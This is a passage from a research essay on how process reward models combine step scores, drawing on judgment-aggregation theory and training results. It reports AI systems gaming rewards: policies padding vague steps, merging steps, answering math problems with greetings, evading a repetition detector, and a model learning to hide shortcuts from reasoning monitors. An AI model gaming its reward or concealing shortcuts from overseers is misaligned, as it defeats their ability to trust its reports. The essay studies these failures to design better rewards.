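Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. A judge has an opportunity if the panel's verdict on some claim differs from the judge's own and the judge could make the two match by voting differently. The opportunity depends only on the voting rule and the votes, but the incentive also depends on what the judge wants.

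Dietrich and List proved that a rule gives no judge such an opportunity exactly when it satisfies independence, as in the earlier theorems, and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an extra vote for a claim never turns acceptance into rejection. Under such a rule, a judge who disagrees with the panel about a claim has already voted on the losing side. Switching sides can't help, and the judge's votes on other claims don't affect the result for this one.

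The converse also holds. Suppose independence fails, so that a judge can change the panel's verdict on research just by changing a vote on teaching. The judge's vote on research is the same in both cases, so the panel's verdict must disagree with it in one of them. A judge who honestly held the views expressed in that case could get the preferred verdict on research by submitting the other set of votes.

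This result holds for yes-or-no votes but not for averages of scores. Suppose one verifier's honest score for a step is 0.60 and two others give it 0.90. If the first verifier reports 0 instead, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.60, which matches its honest score. The median prevents this because it stays at 0.90 however low the first verifier's score is.

Dietrich and List also proved an impossibility theorem for path-connected agendas, in which chains of inference link all the claims. If a rule on such an agenda always gives complete and consistent verdicts, and every claim not settled by logic can pass or fail depending on the votes, then either someone can manipulate the rule or it is a dictatorship.

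The tenure committee's agenda is path-connected in their paper because the members also vote on the regulation that links tenure to teaching and research. If a developer instead fixes the definition of a sound trace in advance, the veto rule remains possible and nobody can manipulate it. A verifier that prefers a step to fail can already veto it, and one that prefers it to pass can't overrule another's veto. The theorem also doesn't apply to conclusion-based voting or supermajority rules, because they leave some claims undecided.

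### What the judges want

An opportunity to manipulate the vote matters only if a judge wants to use it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil-company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause warming but wants a committee to deny it, because the committee's verdict determines a tax. Most of their results concern judges who want the panel to agree with them. Outcome-oriented judges care only about agreement on the conclusion, while reason-oriented judges care only about agreement on the premises. Premise-based voting gives reason-oriented judges no incentive to lie, because it decides each premise by an ordinary majority vote.

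With outcome-oriented judges, premise-based and conclusion-based voting lead to the same conclusion. Under premise-based voting, a judge can never do better than to vote for every premise if they favor tenure and against every premise if they oppose it. If all the judges vote this way, each premise passes exactly when a majority favors tenure. In the example, members 2 and 3 reject both teaching and research, so the candidate is denied tenure, as under conclusion-based voting.

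In the earlier five-step example, premise-based voting accepted 87% of sound traces and conclusion-based voting accepted 63%. If all three verifiers on the panel voted strategically, premise-based voting would also accept only 63%. The votes would be useless as step labels too, because a verifier voting to reject a trace would mark every step wrong.

Training could give verifiers this incentive if a developer rewards each one only when the panel reaches the right verdict on the whole trace. A verifier that considers a trace unsound could gain by marking every step wrong. Withholding the reward when a verifier's verdicts contradict each other, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do with a single verifier, would not prevent this, because marking every step wrong is consistent with failing the trace. Rewarding each verifier for the accuracy of its own step labels would remove the incentive.

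### When judges know less

In the tenure example, member 3 knows how the others will vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss studied judges who know less in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*. In their example, five professors judge a candidate's research, teaching and service. Research and teaching pass by three votes to two and service passes by four to one, so the candidate gets tenure, although only two of the five favor it. Alice, one of the opponents, believes the candidate's research and service are acceptable but the teaching is not. If she votes against research as well as teaching, the application fails. Voting against service instead would not change the outcome, because service would still pass by three to two.

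If Alice cares only about tenure, it doesn't matter that she doesn't know which votes are close. Voting against all three premises can never hurt her chances of getting the tenure decision she wants, whatever the others do. But if she also wants the official record on each premise to be accurate, though tenure still matters most to her, she will want to avoid unnecessary lies. She can't be sure of doing that without knowing which votes are close.

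Terzopoulou and Endriss proved that such judges will vote honestly as long as they don't know how the others voted on two of the premises, even if they know all the other votes. If judges care equally about every claim, premise-based voting gives them no reason to lie even when they know every vote. To overturn the conclusion, a judge has to overturn at least one premise that the judge thinks the panel got right, and so loses at least as much as they gain by lying.

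The result about hidden votes assumes that judges lie only when they are certain it can't backfire. A verifier trained to maximize average reward might lie despite the risk. Suppose tenure is worth 10 points to Alice and each premise 1 point. A lie about research has a 10% chance of blocking tenure, for a net gain of 9 points, and a 30% chance of changing only the verdict on research, for a loss of 1 point. On average the lie gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. Hiding verifiers' votes from each other, though easy, may therefore not be enough to keep them honest.

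### The author sets the agenda

The policy that writes the trace chooses the steps but doesn't score them, so its power is like that of a chair who sets a committee's agenda. It can raise the verdict through its choice of steps even when every step is true and every verifier scores honestly, whereas a dishonest judge has to misreport something.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, analyzed this kind of power with the example of a central bank. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that a majority disagrees, so the chair takes that question off the agenda and has the board vote on two others.

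| Claim | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| The economy will grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Growth implies rising prices | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board accepts that the economy will grow and that growth implies rising prices. Together these mean that prices will rise, which the board would have rejected in a direct vote.

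Dietrich asked which voting rules prevent such reversals, and distinguished three levels of protection:

- **Basic:** the chair can't reverse a verdict on any claim that is itself on the agenda. This requires independence, and the rules for different agendas also have to fit together.
- **Full:** the chair can't reverse verdicts that merely follow from what the panel has accepted, like the one about prices. If the agenda contains more than one question, only dictatorships and rules that ignore the votes provide this.
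- **Focal:** the chair can't reverse a verdict that every member supports, even if it only follows from their votes. If the panel also respects complete agreement among its members, its judgments must always match those of one member, though not always the same one.

Premise-based voting lacks even focal protection. In the three-step example of the doctrinal paradox, it accepts a trace that every verifier rejects. Requiring both basic and focal protection leaves only dictatorships on almost every agenda with at least three questions.

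The same question can also have more than one set of premises. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) adapted an example from Germany's 1991 debate on moving its parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. One member of an imagined committee wants to move both, one only the parliament and one only the government. If the committee votes on each institution separately, both moves pass. If the members keep the same views but vote on whether to move the parliament and whether the two institutions should be in the same city, the first proposal passes and the second fails, so only the parliament moves.

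These results support the idea that a verdict derived from steps depends on how the author divides the argument. The comparison with a chair has limits, though. What the board votes on doesn't change how likely prices are to rise, but a trace with different steps is a different argument and may deserve a different verdict. Dietrich also assumes that judges' views don't change with the agenda, but a verifier may score the same step differently when the text around it changes.

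An author can also change the verdict when there is only one judge, which Dietrich's chair cannot do. A dictatorship is immune to the chair because a consistent judge's opinion of a claim doesn't depend on what else is on the agenda. But a single verifier whose step scores go through a combining rule never forms a separate opinion of the trace, so the author can change the verdict by choosing the steps.

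### Adding, deleting, splitting and merging steps

Suppose a trace has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, in that order. The table shows how four changes affect its verdict, calculated with the scores of the other steps held fixed.

| Change | Minimum | Product | Mean | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Add seven steps at 0.99 to the end | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
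| Delete the weak step | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Split the weak step into three steps at 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Merge the last two steps into one at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

**Adding steps.** A new step raises the mean whenever it scores above the current mean. To raise the mean of a *k*-step trace from *m* to a target *t*, an author must add at least *k*(*t* − *m*)/(0.99 − *t*) steps that score 0.99. Here, a target of 0.90 requires 3 × 0.20/0.09 ≈ 6.7, so seven steps, and a target of 0.95 requires nineteen. Under the final-step rule, one added step is enough, such as a harmless restatement of the answer. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, and it can't raise the product because no score is above 1.

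**Deleting steps.** For the same reason, deleting a step never lowers the minimum or the product. Under the product rule, deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the verdict, even if the step is correct and useful. The minimum rises only if the deleted step alone has the lowest score. Under both rules, an author can therefore gain by leaving out doubtful steps, including ones the argument needs.

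**Splitting steps.** An author can raise the minimum score by spreading one large risk over several steps. A step with a 50% chance of being correct might become ten steps that each have about a 93% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are. The minimum rises from 0.50 to about 0.93, but the argument is as risky as before, and the product stays at 0.50. If the scores are accurate conditional probabilities like these, the chain rule makes their product the same however the argument is divided into steps.

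**Merging steps.** Merging steps helps the author only if the verifier scores longer steps too leniently. An accurate verifier would give the merged step in the table 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which lowers the minimum slightly and leaves the product unchanged. The table assumes that the weak part is harder to notice in a longer passage and that the verifier gives the merged step 0.60.

Merging can also mislead a panel. In *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013) studied a chair who groups separate issues into bundles. In one example, two of five judges reject all three issues, and each of the other three accepts a different pair. Each issue fails three to two when judges vote on it separately. But if judges vote for a bundle when they support at least half of it, a bundle of all three issues passes three to two.

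If judges independently support each issue at least half the time, a chair with many issues can almost always find bundles that get everything approved. If support is less frequent and there are enough judges, the chair almost never gets even one issue through. Verifiers can block this attack by failing a merged step if any part of it is wrong. Under this rule, every judge in the five-judge example would reject the bundle.

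In practice, deleting a weak step usually changes the scores of other steps, which can protect the verdict. If a later step relies on the deleted one, a verifier that checks whether each step follows from what comes before should give the later step a low score because of the gap. The minimum and the product discourage omission only if the verifier detects such gaps.

### Why every useful rule rewards some changes

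Changing the combining rule can't remove the author's influence. If a rule gives different verdicts to different traces, the author can raise the verdict on at least one trace by inserting or deleting a step, even if all the other scores stay the same.

To prove this, let *f* be a rule for traces of any length, and suppose that no insertion or deletion raises its verdict. Take any trace *x* and insert a step to get trace *y*. The insertion doesn't raise the verdict, so *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). Deleting the same step turns *y* back into *x* and doesn't raise the verdict either, so *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*). The two verdicts are therefore equal.

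An author can turn any trace into any other by inserting all the steps of the second and then deleting all the steps of the first. None of these changes alters the verdict, so *f* gives every trace the same verdict. Any rule that distinguishes between traces must therefore reward at least one insertion or deletion.

The proof covers rules with a penalty for length. Subtracting 0.01 from the verdict for every step discourages padding but rewards deleting steps. Even so, an author can't always improve a trace. Under the weakest-link rule, for example, a trace whose steps all score 1 already has the highest possible verdict.

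A change that raises the verdict may also be an honest improvement, such as deleting an irrelevant claim that was wrong or adding a missing explanation. Suppose a one-step argument scores 0.80 because it lacks support. The author adds a supporting step that scores 0.95, which raises the original step's score to 0.90. The minimum rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the product from 0.80 to about 0.86. The argument is better, but a rule under which no insertion or deletion could ever raise the verdict could not reward the change. The aim is therefore a rule and a verifier that reward changes mainly when those changes improve the reasoning.

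### Limiting the author's choice

Dietrich's model includes limits on which agendas the chair may choose. For example, a chair might be unable to put more than three questions to the board, or to remove every financial question. A developer can similarly limit a trace's author by controlling where steps begin and end or which steps the trace must contain.

*PDCR* (2026) describes three ways to divide a trace. Developers can train the model to mark its own steps, look for changes in its confidence, or, most commonly, apply simple rules to the text. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that most systems split at line breaks or other markers, and that the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends and the next begins. A badly placed break can cut a valid step in two, causing a verifier to mark it down because only part of the step is visible.

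If the policy writes the markers or line breaks between steps, it also controls the number of steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw policies split simple operations into many steps under one reward and put whole solutions into a single step under another. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports one-step answers.

*PRPO* (2026) partly takes this choice away from the policy. It divides a trace at a set number of points where the policy was most uncertain about the next piece of text, with a minimum distance between them. If every trace has the same number of segments, an author can't raise the average just by adding more. Seven trivial sentences might all end up in one segment. However, the divisions still depend on the policy's uncertainty, which training can change, and longer segments may make errors harder to notice.

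Requiring certain steps mainly prevents authors from omitting them. Suppose a proof must state its assumptions, treat each of three cases and draw the conclusion, and any missing part scores 0. Leaving out a difficult case reduces both the minimum and the product to 0. If only these five parts count, padding can't raise the average either. The insertion-or-deletion proof no longer applies, because the author can't change the number of scores. But the author can still replace a clear statement with a vague one that the verifier scores higher.

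Whoever writes a fixed list of steps must also know in advance what a good solution contains. That is realistic for a routine calculation or a standard type of proof, but a fixed list could penalize a valid solution that takes an unexpected route. Requiring certain results while leaving the route open would reduce this problem, though the author would regain some freedom to choose the steps.

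## What happened when models were trained on combined step scores

A policy doesn't have to plan to pad, split or omit steps, because training reinforces any such change that happens to raise the verdict.

### The usual return is a sum

Reinforcement learning normally gives each step credit for its own reward and for the rewards that come after it. This credit is called the return. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, the return from step *t* of a *k*-step trace is

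*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻ᵗ*r*ₖ

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training compares the return with a baseline, often the average for other attempts at the same problem, and makes the step more likely if its return is above the baseline.

When the discount factor γ is 1, the return from the first step is the sum of all the step scores. A developer who feeds step scores into a standard training program has therefore already chosen a combining rule, one that rewards longer chains. Five steps scored 0.95 each give a return of 4.75, while twenty give 19. Setting γ to 0.9 narrows the gap, but the longer chain still gets 8.3 and the shorter one 3.9.

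A sum of rewards can behave quite differently depending on how each reward is defined. If each reward is the logarithm of a step score, the undiscounted sum is the logarithm of the product, and every extra step that scores below 1 lowers it. If each reward is the change in a value estimate, *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁, the intermediate estimates cancel and the sum is *V*ₖ − *V*₀, so a step that leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged adds nothing.

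### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (2025) compared summing the step scores themselves with PURE, a method that uses their minimum. Under PURE, the step with the lowest score and every step before it get that lowest score as their return. Steps after it get 0, since they can't change the minimum.

The researchers did this without rewriting the training program. They transformed the scores and let the program add them up as usual. Each score becomes

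*r*ᵢ* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(−*r*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(−*r*ₖ / *T*))

The lowest score gets the largest weight, as the highest error estimate does in LCA. As the temperature *T* approaches 0, the lowest score's weight approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, so the weighted sum approaches the minimum score. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.1.

The table shows a nine-step trace from PURE's training. Steps 1 to 3 plan a solution, and steps 4 to 9 carry it out. The verifier can give negative scores. The last two columns show the results of applying the method's formulas to the paper's scores.

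| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, exact minimum | Return, transform at *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
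| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

If we ignore the baseline, training on the sum encourages the three planning steps and discourages every other step, including step 4, which scored 0.90 but comes just before the mistakes. The policy can most easily increase its reward by planning and then stopping. Training on the minimum encourages no step in this trace, just as a reward based on the final answer would encourage no step in a failed attempt.

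The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on PRM800K. It was good for its time, scoring 57.5 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for Qwen's PRM trained on the same labels. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each problem per update.

When step scores were summed, training collapsed at about the 25th update. By the 80th, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Adding some rewards for right answers did not prevent the collapse. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates. This method also needed about 30% as many updates as training on answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

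Training didn't stay stable when the policy learned from step scores alone. Near update 270, its answers suddenly got much worse while the combined step score kept rising. This happened in every run that used only step scores. Using the minimum delayed reward hacking roughly tenfold but didn't prevent it.

### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

The policies in these experiments found three kinds of reward hacking, and each had a different cause.

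The first was to think about a problem without solving it. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps that named useful identities and proposed combining the results, but it never calculated anything. Vague steps score well because they contain few errors, and summing the scores rewards the policy for writing more of these steps.

The policy also learned to put the whole solution into one step. The cause was the baseline, not the combining rule. One version of the training subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have rewards totaling 0.6, the one with two steps ends up with 0.4 and the one with ten steps ends up with −0.4. Since the program split traces at blank lines, the policy merged its steps by leaving them out. In one single-step solution, it misplaced a triangle's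 corners and gave the length of a median as √545 instead of 30. Using a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps solved the problem.

The third was for the policy to answer mathematics problems with almost nothing, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The verifier scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though nothing followed. This eventually happened in every run that used step scores alone.

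Using the minimum step score does not prevent this third trick, an extreme case of deleting steps, and may even encourage it. A one-line greeting that scores 0.95 beats a real solution whose hardest step scores 0.80. A verifier could detect that the solution was missing if it read the finished response before scoring the first line.

### Adding answers for a tenth of the problems

The most effective remedy in *Stop Summation* was to give the training program the right answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems. On those problems, a correct final answer earned an extra point. The policy learned from step scores on all the problems, but "Thank you." could no longer earn the full reward on the ones with known answers. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in percent.

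| Policy | Untrained | Step scores only | Answers only | Step scores, plus answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best with all three policies, though its best-known result, a five-test average of 53.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, that model scored 82.5% with the mixture and 60.0% with answers alone, a difference of nine problems. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0% with the mixture and 45.3% with answers alone. The case for mixing is stronger with the other two policies, where the mixture leads by more than 3 points even without AMC23.

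The results in the column for step scores alone are also better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers reported the best saved version of each model, from before the models began writing greetings. The combined step score was still rising when the greetings began, so a developer with no answers to check against would not have known when to stop training.

Rewarding correct answers did not always keep training stable. In another run with the mixture, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in a right answer, so the answer checker marked them correct. When the researchers tried giving such responses no reward for the answer, the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

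It is less clear how closely the transform should follow the true minimum. The paper reports an average of 45.6% at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. But the results for 0.1 are identical on every test to those of the Qwen2.5-7B run that used step scores alone, although the temperature experiment was supposed to use the mixture. One of the two sets of results may be a copying error.

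### The minimum against the mean

Averaging the step scores also removes the reward for length, but *Stop Summation* didn't test it. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with taking the minimum on medical multiple-choice questions.

The aim was to improve a model on a set of test questions without knowing the answers. An earlier method has the model answer each question many times and rewards agreement with the most common answer. This can work for mathematics problems with open-ended answers, because wrong attempts rarely produce the same answer, but they often agree when a question has only four or five options. When the researchers turned the same mathematics problems into four-option questions, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

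The paper's own method, PROSE, rewards the reasoning instead. A medical PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the lowest estimate becomes the reward for the whole response. PROSE gives every step in a response the same credit, whereas PURE calculates a separate return for each step.

On one of the datasets, they trained a model with the minimum and again with the mean, keeping everything else the same.

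| | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Combined step score late in training | about 0.73 to 0.75 | close to 1.0 |
| Change in accuracy from the untrained model | +8.5 points | −0.9 points |

When the step scores were averaged, the policy received an almost perfect reward for answers that were slightly worse than before training. Fan, Pu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which extra high-scoring steps make a weak one harder to detect in the average.

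Dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation when the mean is so high. A response with one step that scores 0.2 needs at least 79 perfect steps to average 0.99. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), so 80 steps could average only about 25 tokens each. The policy probably also learned to write steps that the verifier overrated. If so, those responses would have had a high minimum too, and the minimum may have had an advantage because it made such responses harder to find.

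PROSE also gives a response zero reward if a program can't extract an answer from it, whatever its step scores. The PRM scores only the reasoning, so without this rule a policy could get a high reward by reasoning well and never choosing an option. The rule would also give "Thank you." a zero, which may help explain why the minimum held up better here than in PURE's runs on step scores alone. The rule doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a response with a few safe remarks and a guessed letter still gets its full step score.

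Across four medical datasets, PROSE raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for training on the most common answer. PROSE trained the model on the test questions, but without their answers. A model trained on one dataset, then frozen and tested on the other three, still beat the untrained model by 1 to 9 points. The largest gain was on the dataset most similar to the training questions.

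### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

It is harder to notice that a model has left out only the reasoning that would have counted against it than to spot a greeting or a missing answer. Google found evidence of such omissions in a training run that had accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of its safety work on the model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

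During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to these signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

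In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

The same kind of omission can raise a combined step score. Suppose a trace has nineteen steps that score 0.90 and one that scores 0.10 because the model writes that it will copy the expected output instead of computing it. Deleting that step raises the mean from 0.86 to 0.90 and the minimum from 0.10 to 0.90. Using the minimum therefore gives the largest reward for leaving out an admission, although it is also the hardest rule to fool by padding.

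Google's run shows that a model can learn to omit such admissions while still taking the shortcuts. It doesn't show that using the minimum step score makes this worse than using the mean, because Google penalized the reasoning directly and did not compare combining rules. A developer who sees fewer bad steps after training would also need to check the solutions, for example by running a program on inputs the model has not seen.

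### How rewards for agents handle length

Agents that operate software can take many routes to the same result, so their rewards need to account for length. In *SeekJudge*, Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a longer attempt gets no extra reward. A step scores 0.15 if it completes part of the task, 0 if it is only on the right path, and −0.15 if it is a harmful mistake.

An agent could still dilute a mistake by adding neutral steps, but it would gain little, because the doubled average can change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction. The rest of the reward comes from a score for the whole attempt. Each step of pointless repetition also carries a penalty of 0.05.

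The evidence that this average helps comes from one policy working with presentation software. Adding it to the score for the whole attempt raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Success was 35.9% with a plain yes-or-no verdict from the same judge. Success rates typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so the gain over the plain verdict could be due to chance.

Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own score on top of the shared reward. The effect on success ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3 across six settings, with no consistent benefit.

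*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* instead discourages short responses by penalizing unused actions. A reply as short as the greetings from PURE's policies would therefore get a low reward. The paper's reward for the final research proposal combines scores in two ways. It takes the minimum for feasibility, because one impossible phase can make the whole project fail, and the average for novelty and relevance.

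*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into groups of actions with a common subgoal, and multiplies each action's score by its group's score. A well-executed action therefore gets little credit if its group contributes nothing to the task. Training compares each product with those of all other steps in attempts at the same task, and adds the result to the credit for the outcome. The method never adds step scores together, so a step's credit doesn't include the scores of later steps, and extra steps can't increase the reward for an earlier one.

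### Where other rewards did as well

Several results in these papers count against a general preference for the minimum step score, or for step scores at all. In *Stop Summation*, the smallest policy scored 40.6% when only its answers were rewarded and 40.3% when the reward was the minimum step score. The larger policies scored 1 to 2 points higher with the minimum, a gap small enough that step scores look more like a substitute for answer rewards than an improvement on them.

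In the medical experiments, much of the benefit came from the verifier rather than from using the minimum as a reward. On one dataset, rewarding the most common answer gave 67.2% accuracy, and PROSE reached 72.4%. When the researchers used the PRM only to choose which answer to treat as right, and rewarded agreement with that answer, accuracy was 70.9%, which is about 70% of PROSE's gain over rewarding the most common answer.

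The results also depended on policy size. With Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, training on the minimum step score did better than using the same PRM to select the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. With 1.7 billion parameters, selection did better on three of the four datasets and on average (63.3% to 61.4%). Fan, Pu and colleagues suggest that a weak policy may occasionally produce a good response that the PRM can select, but be unable to learn to reason that well consistently.

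For research proposals, rewarding only the finished proposal gave the best overall balance. Adding step rewards made the main 8-billion-parameter agent's proposals more original, but less varied and lower in predicted citation impact. It badly damaged another agent that had the same actions but no control over how creatively to perform each one. The share of comparisons in which a judge preferred that agent's proposals to reference proposals for originality fell from 46.6% to 6.5%. The step rewards were averaged, with a penalty for missing actions, so correcting for length did not prevent these problems.

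On computer tasks, Shang and colleagues compared two sources of step scores using the same training method. Rewarding only outcomes gave a success rate of 30.4%, averaged over three runs. Adding step scores from SeekJudge gave 31.4%, and adding scores from their own verifier gave 34.5%. Switching verifiers therefore raised the success rate more than adding SeekJudge's scores did. In a test of the verifier rather than of training, their product rule judged steps more accurately than a sum did, at 81.3% to 76.9%.

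A reward can fail badly even when it combines no step scores. Wan and colleagues tracked how often each judge passed an agent's attempts during training, and how often the benchmark's own programmed checks passed them. With SeekJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points and the checks' pass rate rose by 9.5, so the checks did not confirm 4.2 points of the judge's increase. With a rival judge that gave each attempt a single yes-or-no verdict, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the checks' pass rate rose by 5.1, leaving 25.0 points unconfirmed.

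Even the two direct comparisons of rules are limited in scope. *Stop Summation* compared the minimum with the sum in mathematics, and PROSE compared it with the mean on one medical dataset. Neither trained a policy on the product or the last score. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find a verifier's weaknesses sooner or have less need to exploit them.

Both verifiers were also trained to score whether each step is correct. Taking the minimum suits such scores, so the results may not carry over to value estimates.
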